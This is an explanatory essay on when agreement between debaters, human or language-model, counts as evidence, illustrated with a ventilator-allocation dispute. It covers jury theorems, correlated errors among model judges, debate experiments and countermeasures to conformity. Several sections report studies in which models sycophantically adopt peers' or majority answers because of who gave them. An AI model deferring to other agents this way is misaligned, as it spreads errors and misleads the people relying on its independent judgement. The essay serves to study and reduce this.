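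An organiser usually knows only how many proposals a panel accepts overall, but even that figure limits how much an acceptance can count as evidence. If half of all proposals are sound and a panel accepts 95 in 100, it must accept at least 45 of the 50 unsound ones. Its acceptance can then raise the probability that a proposal is sound from 50% to at most 53% (50/95). The near-universal acceptance of redrafted proposals in Cooper and Velásquez's experiment is weak evidence for the same reason, unless almost all the redrafts were sound, in which case there was little doubt to begin with.

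The organiser can estimate how often a panel accepts unsound proposals by planting some. One might require an equal lottery between 40 years and 4 months, which both A and B have said they reject. If the panel accepts most of the planted proposals, its agreement on the real one is very weak evidence. If it rejects them all, the judge should still be careful about relying on its agreement, because planted flaws are easier to notice than subtle ones.

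*Unanimity Without Persuasion* shows agreement losing its value as evidence when a panel judged computer code, a task with correct answers. Before the discussion, about two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions had at least one dissenting judge. After three rounds, every wrong decision was unanimous, though accuracy had barely changed. Nearly all the right decisions were also unanimous by then, so unanimity no longer helped distinguish right decisions from wrong ones.

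### Many judges who agree

The usual argument that a larger panel would solve the problem is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the theorem for voters who choose between two options, one of them correct. Each votes independently and has the same chance of being right, which is above 50%. Under these conditions, as an odd-numbered group grows, its majority becomes more likely to be right, and that likelihood approaches 100%.

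Take five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

If five judges decide independently between two answers and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right about 98% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem also covers judges who are right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding judges makes it worse.

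The size of the majority matters too. A 5–0 vote by judges who are each right 60% of the time raises a 50% belief to 88%, but a 3–2 vote raises it only to 60%, the same as one judge's vote would.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but they think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises. They see a tension between independence and competence, which can arise in the ventilator case. If all the judges read the same misleading hospital records, they will tend to make the same mistake, so their votes aren't independent. Their votes might be independent if we take those records as given, but then most of the judges are probably wrong about this case, and the theorem no longer favours the majority.

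### Judges who make the same mistakes

A common formula estimates how many independent judges would carry the same information as a panel whose errors are correlated:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For five judges and *r* = 0.6, the effective number of judges is 5 / 3.4 = 1.47. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.67 here.

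The formula comes from the variance of the panel's average error. *SLMJury* (2026) gives this variance as *e*(1 − *e*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*, where *e* is each judge's error rate. The square bracket equals 1 when the judges are independent, so it measures how much information is lost to correlation. The calculation treats all judges as equally accurate and every pair as about equally correlated. It also requires an answer key, because the judges' errors can't be counted without one.

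A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for current models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how often GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers, according to trusted labels. On one set of questions each model was right about 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On a second set, about safety, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the models' average of 71%. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

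Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges on whether one sentence follows from another. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed.

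Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority of all eleven was right less often (91.5%) than the majority of the three models from different companies (93.3%).

Shared errors can make a unanimous vote much weaker evidence. Suppose that five judges all take their answer from one shared source 60% of the time and otherwise judge independently, and that the source and each independent judge are right 60% of the time. The correlation between any two judges is then *r* = 0.6. The majority is right 63% of the time, only slightly less than the 68% it would reach if the judges were always independent. But a 5–0 vote raises a 50% belief only to 62%, whereas five independent judges would raise it to 88%.

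Dissent is therefore worth re-examining. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) found that when three different models split, the minority was right about a quarter of the time. This doesn't justify an organiser overruling majorities, since a language model that tried to identify the cases where the minority was right did more harm than good.

### Whether the debate adds anything

The jury theorem concerns votes that people cast without consulting one another, so it applies most naturally to the verdicts A and B gave before the debate. Debate makes their verdicts less independent, but it could still be worthwhile if it makes each debater more likely to be right.

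In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue that debate alone does not make answers more accurate. They gave seven tests to five copies of a small model and compared several debate designs with a simple vote on the copies' first answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9% and the best debate design 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Qwen's gap came entirely from an arithmetic test, and on the other six tests both methods averaged about 73%. Debate took much more computation than voting and did not improve accuracy overall.

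To explain this, they describe each debater's belief in a way that resembles an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one. The debater draws a ball to choose its answer, puts it back, looks at all five debaters' answers, and adds one ball for each. On average three of the five answers are right, so the urn will hold six right balls out of ten, and the chance of a right answer is still 60%. In general, if the urn holds *S* balls and a share *p* of them are right, then after *n* answers the expected share is

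(*pS* + *pn*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value. In a particular debate, four right answers would raise the share to 70% and two would lower it to 50%, but the gains and losses cancel out on average.

Seeing the same answers also makes the debaters' later vote less reliable. In this example, a vote is right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 66.7% of the time after one round. Each debater is as accurate as before, but all five now tend to be wrong at the same time.

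The result depends on the strong assumptions that the debaters are identical, see all of each other's answers, and answer at the same time. If each debater sees only its neighbours' answers, an individual debater's belief may rise or fall in expectation. If the debaters differ, individual beliefs can also change predictably, although the group's combined belief stays level if everyone sees everyone's answers and all the urns start with the same number of balls. The most important assumption is that debaters count answers and ignore reasons, so a debater who finds a mistake in someone's argument cannot use it.

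The measurements fit the theory only roughly. Choi and colleagues describe the debaters' average accuracy as essentially flat over five rounds. That holds on most tests, but on formal logic Qwen's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

Later work looks for conditions under which debate does help. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that expected belief can drift toward the right answer if debaters give more weight to confident answers and their confidence is a reliable guide to correctness. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) cites a rival proof that debate can beat voting if at least one debater begins with an answer that clearly fits the truth better than the alternatives. The paper treats this proof as compatible with the martingale result, because such an answer breaks the symmetry on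 which the martingale depends.

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state the condition under which debate improves accuracy. If debaters currently give the right answer a 60% chance, the reasons they exchange will raise that chance only if more than 60% of the support those reasons add goes to the right answer. If 55% does, the debate lowers their accuracy even though the arguments favour the truth.

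They also found that debate improved a newer model's answers but not those of a small older model. On 60 moral questions with agreed answers, the newer model scored 30% by voting and 50% after an ordinary debate. Its scores in the other seven subjects changed by about three points at most, so something peculiar to the moral questions may explain the jump. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the debaters who changed their answers only after seeing reasons went from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right.

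### Why reasonable people may still differ

One theorem seems to imply that A and B *ought* to end up agreeing. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that if two people follow Bayes' rule, start with the same prior probabilities, and have common knowledge of each other's current probability for a claim, those current probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two probabilities, both know that the other knows them, and so on.

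Suppose A and B both start at 50% on whether the doctors' forecasts are reliable. Each privately consults a source that is right 80% of the time. A's source points to yes, so A moves to 80%, and B's points to no, so B moves to 20%. When they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other learned, without exchanging the evidence itself. The two findings cancel out, so both return to 50%.

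This need not apply to moral disagreements, because people may not start with the same priors. Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that saving more years matters more than equal chances, B thinks there is a 10% chance, and neither bases that figure on evidence the other person lacks. They then hear an argument that both consider three times as likely to come up if the claim is true as if it is false. A's odds rise from 9 to 27, which is a 96% chance, and B's from 1/9 to 1/3, which is 25%. They still disagree, although both have responded correctly to the same argument.

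Some philosophers would reply that reason permits only one starting point, in which case A or B began with a mistake. Aumann's theorem doesn't settle that, since it assumes a shared prior, but it is more useful for the factual part of the dispute. If A and B had no earlier reason to differ about the forecasts, and still differ after discussing them, one of them probably doubts the other's information or reasoning, and the organiser should ask which.

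### Whether to move before hearing an argument

Philosophers have debated at length whether B should become less confident on learning that A disagrees, before hearing any of A's reasons. They usually assume that A and B are epistemic peers, meaning that they know the evidence and arguments equally well and are equally intelligent, careful and free from bias.

Adam Elga defends the equal weight view, on which B should give a peer's judgement as much weight as their own. If B thinks treating the younger patient has a 30% chance of being right and A says 90%, B should move to about 60%. David Christensen reaches a similar conclusion using an example where two friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill and get $43 and $45. Neither should assume that the other slipped, because they are equally good at arithmetic. According to Seminar's *Persistent disagreement*, Richard Feldman and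 Hilary Kornblith also think that peers should moderate their views.

Thomas Kelly (2006) disagrees, arguing that a peer's belief shows something about how strong the evidence is but is not itself further evidence about the disputed question. His examples include whether Harry Truman was morally justified in dropping the atomic bomb on Japan. If two peers disagree and only one has assessed the arguments well, that person may keep their view. Kelly later allowed that a peer's opinion carries some weight, but held that the original arguments still count too. The difficulty is that someone who has assessed the arguments badly usually feels just as sure of having assessed them well.

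Elga's equal weight view doesn't require moral opponents to meet in the middle unless they regard each other as equally reliable on such matters. He points out that people who disagree about abortion, for instance, usually don't, because they disagree about many related questions too. This fits how people behave, but it also lets a debater discount an opponent who disagrees with them about enough other things.

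If Elga and Christensen are right, B may be responding sensibly by moving toward A's view after seeing only A's verdict, even though the change would count as conformity in a controlled rerun. On Kelly's original view, the same change would be a mistake if B's first judgement was well founded. In either case, a judge must avoid counting the same opinion twice. If B moves toward A's view because A is a careful thinker, B's new verdict partly repeats A's, so both A and the hospital would be wrong to treat it as independent confirmation.

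It is hard to tell whether language models are as reliable as human debaters on moral questions. Developers can measure how often a model answers medical questions correctly, but they have no comparable score for contested moral dilemmas, so a model's verdict without an argument gives a human debater little reason to change position.

### What agreement could be evidence of

All these calculations assume that one answer is right. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems, and it is controversial in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have used moral disagreement to support anti-realism, which denies that there are objective moral facts.

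Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone believes. For a realist, agreement between two debaters is evidence in the same way as matching accounts from two witnesses, provided they judged separately, tend to be right about such matters, and would have said so if they disagreed. A realist should therefore want debaters with different backgrounds and training to give their first verdicts in private. The second condition is the hardest to establish, because we have no independent way to check whether anyone is right about hard cases more than half the time. Whole societies once agreed that slavery was acceptable. The realist can test debaters on clear cases, but success there may not carry over to the ventilator case. Parfit's argument that the main moral theories converge would help a little if it succeeded, since supporters of different theories could then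 confirm one another's answers.

Constructivists hold that a procedure of reasoning or agreement in some way produces moral norms, so agreement under the right conditions can help to *make* a norm valid. In Habermas's version, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it, with its consequences, as a participant in an open discussion. Nobody may exclude or coerce a participant, everyone may raise objections, and only the better argument should carry weight. Habermas therefore demands much more of the debate than a realist would. If A and B agree on a rule for ventilators without hearing from older patients, disabled people or the nurses who must apply it, they have left out people whose acceptance the rule needs. Adding twenty more debaters like A and B would not fix this. Language models can suggest what the absent people might say, but they can't accept a rule on their behalf.

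Scanlon's contractualism, which philosophers often classify with constructivism, relies less on actual agreement. The test is whether anyone could *reasonably* reject a principle. People may accept a principle they had good reason to reject, perhaps because they were tired or badly informed, and they may reject one out of stubbornness. A debate is then mainly a search for objections, and a unanimous vote is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough. If 19 debaters accept a rule and one points out that it would repeatedly deny ventilators to people with a particular disability, the judge has to assess that objection on its merits, regardless of the 19 votes.

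Expressivists, the best-known non-cognitivists, think that moral judgements express attitudes such as approval, or plans for how to act. On their view, if A and B come to agree, they now share an attitude, and there is no independent moral fact for their agreement to indicate. Debate can still be useful, because expressivists can say that some attitudes rest on false beliefs or conflict with a person's other commitments, and that argument can improve them. Many also think that people can properly call moral judgements true or false. The debate then needs accurate information and sincere participants, and the organiser should check that the attitude lasts. An agreement that meets these conditions is good evidence of what the participants will support next month, which is important to a hospital whose staff must carry out the rule. It is unclear whether language models have attitudes to express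 at all.

The choice of debaters depends on what the agreement is for, and the organiser can make it without settling which of these philosophers is right. If the hospital wants evidence about which rule is correct, it should pay for judges who make different mistakes. If it wants a rule that patients and staff could accept, it has to ask patients and staff, even though their votes will be far from independent because they will have talked to one another.

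## Reducing pressure and recording the disagreement that remains

An agreement reached under less pressure is more useful to the hospital, whatever the hospital wants it for. An organiser can remove some of that pressure, but every countermeasure has a drawback, and several also make debaters slower to accept a good argument.

### Secret ballots

A secret ballot before the debate keeps participants from learning at the start which side is larger, and another at the end lets them change sides privately. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth points to the majority on the first ballot as a sign of how powerful majorities are. She thinks their power comes from unanimity, so even a challenger who is wrong makes it easier for others to disagree.

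The organiser should therefore keep the totals secret as well as the names. The organiser can collect reasons with the first ballot and circulate each distinct argument once, so that debaters see the case for each verdict but not how many people support it. The drawback is that debaters lose the count of competent colleagues on each side, which can be good evidence. When only A and B vote, hiding names does little, because each can work out the other's vote from the total. The organiser should then give the result only to the judge.

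### Hiding who said what

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested whether models respond to an answer's content or to its owner. Five copies of a model answered questions with known answers, and each then saw one other copy's answer. When the two differed, the researchers recorded how often a copy adopted the other's answer and how often it repeated its own. They describe the difference as

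adoption rate − repeat rate = [(*a*₂ − *a*₁) + (*w*₂ − *w*₁)] / *T*

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the copy's prior belief in its own answer and in the other's, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the extra weight each answer gets because of whose it is, and *T* is the copy's total belief across all answers. If the organiser deletes the author labels, the copy can't weight the answers differently, so *w*₂ − *w*₁ should fall to zero.

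With labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the other copy's answer to medical questions 80% of the time and repeated its own 19%. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. The labels favoured the other copy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test. Both exceptions came from Mistral 7B, which on arithmetic adopted the other copy's answer more often without labels.

A copy that chose at random between the two answers would also split them evenly. But on the medical questions, changes from right to wrong fell by 64.3%, while changes from wrong to right fell by only 14.9%. Each percentage is relative to its own starting rate, so the two don't show how many correct answers were saved or lost. The difference still suggests that the labels spread errors more than they helped to correct them.

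Without labels showing who wrote each answer, a debater might not recognise its own earlier answer, and then it can't explain why it gave that answer up. The organiser can keep the labels during the debate and then show both cases, unlabelled, to a fresh copy of each model. When the debaters are people, colleagues may recognise each other's writing even without labels.

### Copies that debate and copies that work alone

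In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared three ways for ten copies of a small model to work on a question for two further rounds. In the first, a debate, each copy read the answers and reasoning of the other nine. In the second, each saw only its own previous answer. In the third, each read reasoning about unrelated problems, to control for the effect of a longer message. The ten copies decided by vote. The questions were arithmetic problems with large numbers and university-level multiple-choice questions.

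| Model and test | Debate | Alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, university | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, university | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, university | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Debate was never more accurate than working alone, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used between two and three and a half times as much text. But it usually produced more agreement. On the university questions, 90% of Qwen's copies gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 82% after working alone. In a preliminary arithmetic test, copies of the larger Qwen2.5-32B also agreed more after debate (96.5% against 79.3%) but were less accurate (58.6% against 63.0%).

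The paper reports that copies adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time, but this figure is weaker evidence of conformity than it looks because it probably includes many copies that simply kept their original answer. It comes from Qwen on the university questions, where about 87% of the copies already gave the same answer before seeing any others.

Whether minority answers survive matters more to someone recording a debate. At least one of Llama's ten copies had the right answer to 89% of the university questions after working alone, compared with 69% after debate. Some of the right answers before debate were lucky, since ten copies spread over four options will often include the right one. But luck is not enough to explain Ministral's losses in arithmetic. Of the 100 problems that its copies solved alone but not in debate, 56 had a correct majority on the first ballot. An organiser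 who kept only the final vote would have no record of those majorities.

### Different models instead of copies

If copies of a model reinforce one another's mistakes, a mixed group of models should do better. Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* with logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie, and a spy may do either. Groups of three or four models discussed the characters one at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion.

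The strength of the models mattered most. Mixed groups of strong models did modestly better than three copies of one strong model, while groups of weak models gained almost nothing from changes to the procedure. Variety also has a drawback, because a mixed group may include a weak model that can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

Accuracy rose during these debates, from 17% to 69% on puzzles with four characters. But there was no comparison group that reconsidered the puzzles without discussion, and in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, Qwen's arithmetic score more than doubled when its copies worked alone for two more rounds. Some of the gain that Wu and colleagues report may therefore come from reconsidering the puzzles rather than discussing them.

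They also conclude that majority pressure stops models from correcting their mistakes. Models that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer over 97% of the time. Among models that began in a wrong majority, the best corrected itself in 34.4% of cases and the worst in 3.6%. However, these models had made the mistake themselves, so the puzzle's difficulty could explain their failure just as well as pressure could.

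In their results, groups with no clear majority at the start ended up getting about 8.5 percentage points more of the characters right, after allowing for other factors, but agreed less. This suggests an easy precaution, which is to invite one debater for each position so that nobody starts outnumbered.

Both experiments use questions with correct answers, and Wu and colleagues say that other standards may suit subjects where the evidence is ambiguous. The experiments' accuracy figures provide little evidence about ethics, where a debater may learn of an objection that rechecking would never have revealed. The method of comparison may still apply. For the ventilator case, the organiser can measure whether debate makes verdicts more alike than working alone does, and whether it eliminates verdicts that some debaters held at the start.

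### A sincere dissenter or an assigned one

Nemeth's experiments suggest that a committee whose members all favour the younger patient should look for someone who believes in a lottery, rather than ask a member to argue for one. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), adapted from her book, describes one of the experiments. Each participant learned on the first ballot that two others shared her view that the compensation in a case should be low. A third person either agreed too or argued for high compensation, sometimes as a sincere opinion and sometimes because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The experimenters scripted the same arguments for the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate, and afterwards coded the thoughts that each participant wrote down.

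Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison the devil's advocate mainly led people to reinforce their original view. They then measured the number and quality of solutions people produced and varied what people knew about the devil's advocate's own opinion. People did better with a sincere dissenter than with any of the three versions of the devil's advocate, including one whose real opinion matched the assigned side. In the interview, Nemeth explains that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

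An assigned opponent can still be useful. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which people develop a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Neither method used a sincere dissenter, so the experiment can't show how much the committee would lose by assigning a dissenter instead of using a sincere one.

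For language models, the nearest equivalent of sincerity is a verdict given without a persona. An organiser could test whether sincerity matters by giving fresh debaters the same argument for a lottery, telling half of them that it is the other model's own verdict and the rest that it is an assigned position.

### Telling debaters to hold out

An organiser can also instruct debaters to change their verdict only if they can name a reason they hadn't considered. This lets debaters keep disagreeing and gives the judge a recorded reason to check when one of them changes verdict. But a fluent model can always name a reason, and the evidence that such instructions help is poor. Adversarial instructions in the Reddit debates mostly produced more deadlock, and encouraging copies of GPT-4o to be independent suppressed good changes along with bad ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna suspect that forced dissent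 would make debaters attack sound reasoning too, though they did not test this.

Instructions may also be too weak to solve the problem. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo found that models in four families already gave way to their peers before they were trained on human judgements, and that this training somewhat reduced the tendency. If so, rewarding models for pleasing people is not the original cause of it.

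### Interrupting a debate when debaters copy

Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, describe a system that watches for trouble while the debate is running. It interrupts in three situations:

- Most debaters repeat their answers from one round to the next without reaching agreement.
- Most debaters swap answers with each other.
- A debater adopts another's answer with an explanation that scores above 80% on a measure of similarity to the other's.

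Another model then rewrites the question to make it clearer, and the debaters try again. On 100 everyday moral scenarios with agreed answers, this raised accuracy from 52% to 70% for three Llama 3 models, but only from 77% to 78% for three GPT models.

The rewriting is unsuitable for a disputed moral question. The researchers trained the rewriting model on examples with known answers and told it to make sure that the new question would lead to the right answer. One of their examples is whether it was ethical to put metal pieces into a washing machine. The new version adds the damage to the machine and possible negligence as points to consider, which gives away the expected answer, "unethical". A similar rewrite of the ventilator case might add how many years each patient would lose, which would settle the debate in A's favor before it began. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that their method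 assumes a single correct answer.

The interruptions are more useful. An organiser can pause the debate when B's explanation starts to resemble A's and ask B to apply the reason to a new case. Similar wording alone doesn't prove that B copied A.

### The price of resistance

Yao and colleagues criticise CONSENSAGENT for treating sycophancy as purely harmful, because the same readiness to yield lets a debater adopt a right answer from someone else. This is the main difficulty with every measure in this section, since a debater who never yields resists pressure but also can't be persuaded by a good argument.

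This trade-off can be measured by the reruns with an irrelevant argument. In the earlier invented example, B switched in 30% of runs after an irrelevant argument and in 70% after A's real one. Suppose an instruction to hold out reduces these rates to 10% and 40%. A switch is then better evidence that A's reasons mattered, since it is 4 times as likely after the real argument as after the irrelevant one, up from 2.3 times. But A's argument now fails in 60% of runs instead of 30%, and a refusal to switch is less reliable evidence that the argument was weak.

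The better setting depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A hospital about to adopt a permanent rule should prefer debaters who are hard to move, because a false agreement could affect many patients. A group still looking for considerations it has missed should accept more false agreement to make its debaters more open.

If possible, the organiser should change what debaters see rather than tell them how stubborn to be. Removing labels reduced bad changes much more than good ones on the medical questions, whereas instructing GPT-4o's copies did not. The two experiments used different models and tests, so this preference is tentative. The organiser can check any measure by running both the real and the irrelevant argument with and without it.

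### When agreement should be the aim

Some debates should not aim at agreement. Dutilh Novaes (2020), in *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?*, distinguishes three purposes of argument: improving knowledge, building consensus so people can act together, and managing conflict. She calls two parties adversaries if they pursue interests that can't both be satisfied. In her view, an argument should be adversarial in proportion to the conflict of interests that existed before it began.

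Two doctors who both want a fair policy can criticise each other's reasons and still be cooperating. Consensus is a reasonable aim for them because the ward needs one rule. But if the debate is between the younger patient's wife and the older patient's daughter, each stands to lose someone, and asking them to reach consensus would mean asking one of them to consent to that loss. They need a fair hearing and a procedure both can accept, and the organiser shouldn't count the daughter's refusal to agree as a failure of reasoning.

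Dutilh Novaes also warns that aiming for consensus can protect those who already have power. If a hospital manager expects a calm discussion that ends in agreement, a disabled patient with good reason to be angry may seem unreasonable just for objecting. Dutilh Novaes suggests the more powerful side should generally be less adversarial.

Her definition is hard to apply to moral disputes because she describes interests as states of affairs that people wish to bring about. By that definition, even the two doctors are adversaries, since they want incompatible rules, yet she treats disagreement as distinct from adversariality. A practical way to distinguish the two is to ask each debater privately what they would lose if the other side were right, which for a doctor might be only the argument.

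### When to stop without agreement

The organiser should announce the stopping rules before the first round, so that nobody can prolong the debate until the other side gives in.

1. Stop after the planned number of exchanges. Add one more only if someone introduced a new fact, reason or case in the last exchange and the others haven't yet answered it.
2. Stop if a full round adds nothing new, even if the verdicts are still moving. Further movement would probably come from the discussion itself.
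3. Stop if both sides accept the same facts and can state each other's case, and their verdicts on new parallel cases no longer change. They have probably reached a difference in weight that more argument won't remove.
4. Stop if a debater says that they are agreeing in order to finish. Record their last verdict from before that point.
5. If a decision is due, use the fallback announced at the start and record it as a procedure, not as agreement.

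The first two rules require someone to judge what counts as new. That person should not be a debater, and ideally should not know which side is ahead.

### A one-page report

The form below records an invented ending to the ventilator debate, with two members of hospital staff as the debaters.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Who should get the one free ventilator, a patient who would gain about 40 years or one who would gain about 10? |
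| Procedure | Private first ballot, two simultaneous written exchanges, mediator's draft, private final ballot. Announced fallback: an equal lottery. |
| Remaining pressure | A is senior to B on the ward. |
| Starting verdicts | A: treat the younger patient (confidence 8 out of 10). B: draw lots (7). |
| Final verdicts | A: treat the younger patient (7). B: draw lots (6). |
| What changed | A would now draw lots if one patient would gain less than twice as many years as the other. B would now treat the patient with more to gain if the ratio is above five. |
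| Tests | On ten new cases, judged before and after the debate, A changed two verdicts and B three, all as their new rules require. Neither changed again a week later. Nobody reconsidered the cases without a debate, so reflection alone may explain some of the changes. |
| Agreed facts | Doctors rank similar patients wrongly in about 25% of cases, which doesn't by itself justify a lottery. |
| Agreed reasons | The patients have equal moral status, and more years of life are better than fewer. |
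| Agreed rule | Draw lots below a ratio of two. Treat the patient with more to gain above five. |
| Compromise for this case | A lottery with a 70% chance for the younger patient and 30% for the older, and no later withdrawal of the ventilator. A rates it 5 out of 10 and B rates it 6. |
| Remaining dissent | Ratios from two to five. A: "Thirty extra years are too many to leave to chance." B: "Ten years is everything the older patient has left." |
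| Reopen the rule if | Records show that doctors rank such patients wrongly about half the time; a patient, nurse or disability group raises an objection not considered here; or a disability is the reason for the difference in expected years. |

The first condition for reopening is based on expected years of life. If doctors ranked the patients wrongly half the time, treating the one with the better forecast would yield 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 years on average, the same as an equal lottery. A would then have no case for relying on forecasts. The conditions apply only to the rule for future patients, because the compromise forbids moving the ventilator once someone is on it.

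Each debater should write their own dissent and approve its final wording, because a mediator who summarises it may soften it. The form also lists the compromise separately from the final verdicts, since both debaters would still decide the case as they did at the start.

For a debate between language models, the organiser should add each model's name and version, its verdict without a persona, and how often it switched in each version of the rerun. They should also attach all first-ballot answers, including those nobody defended by the end.
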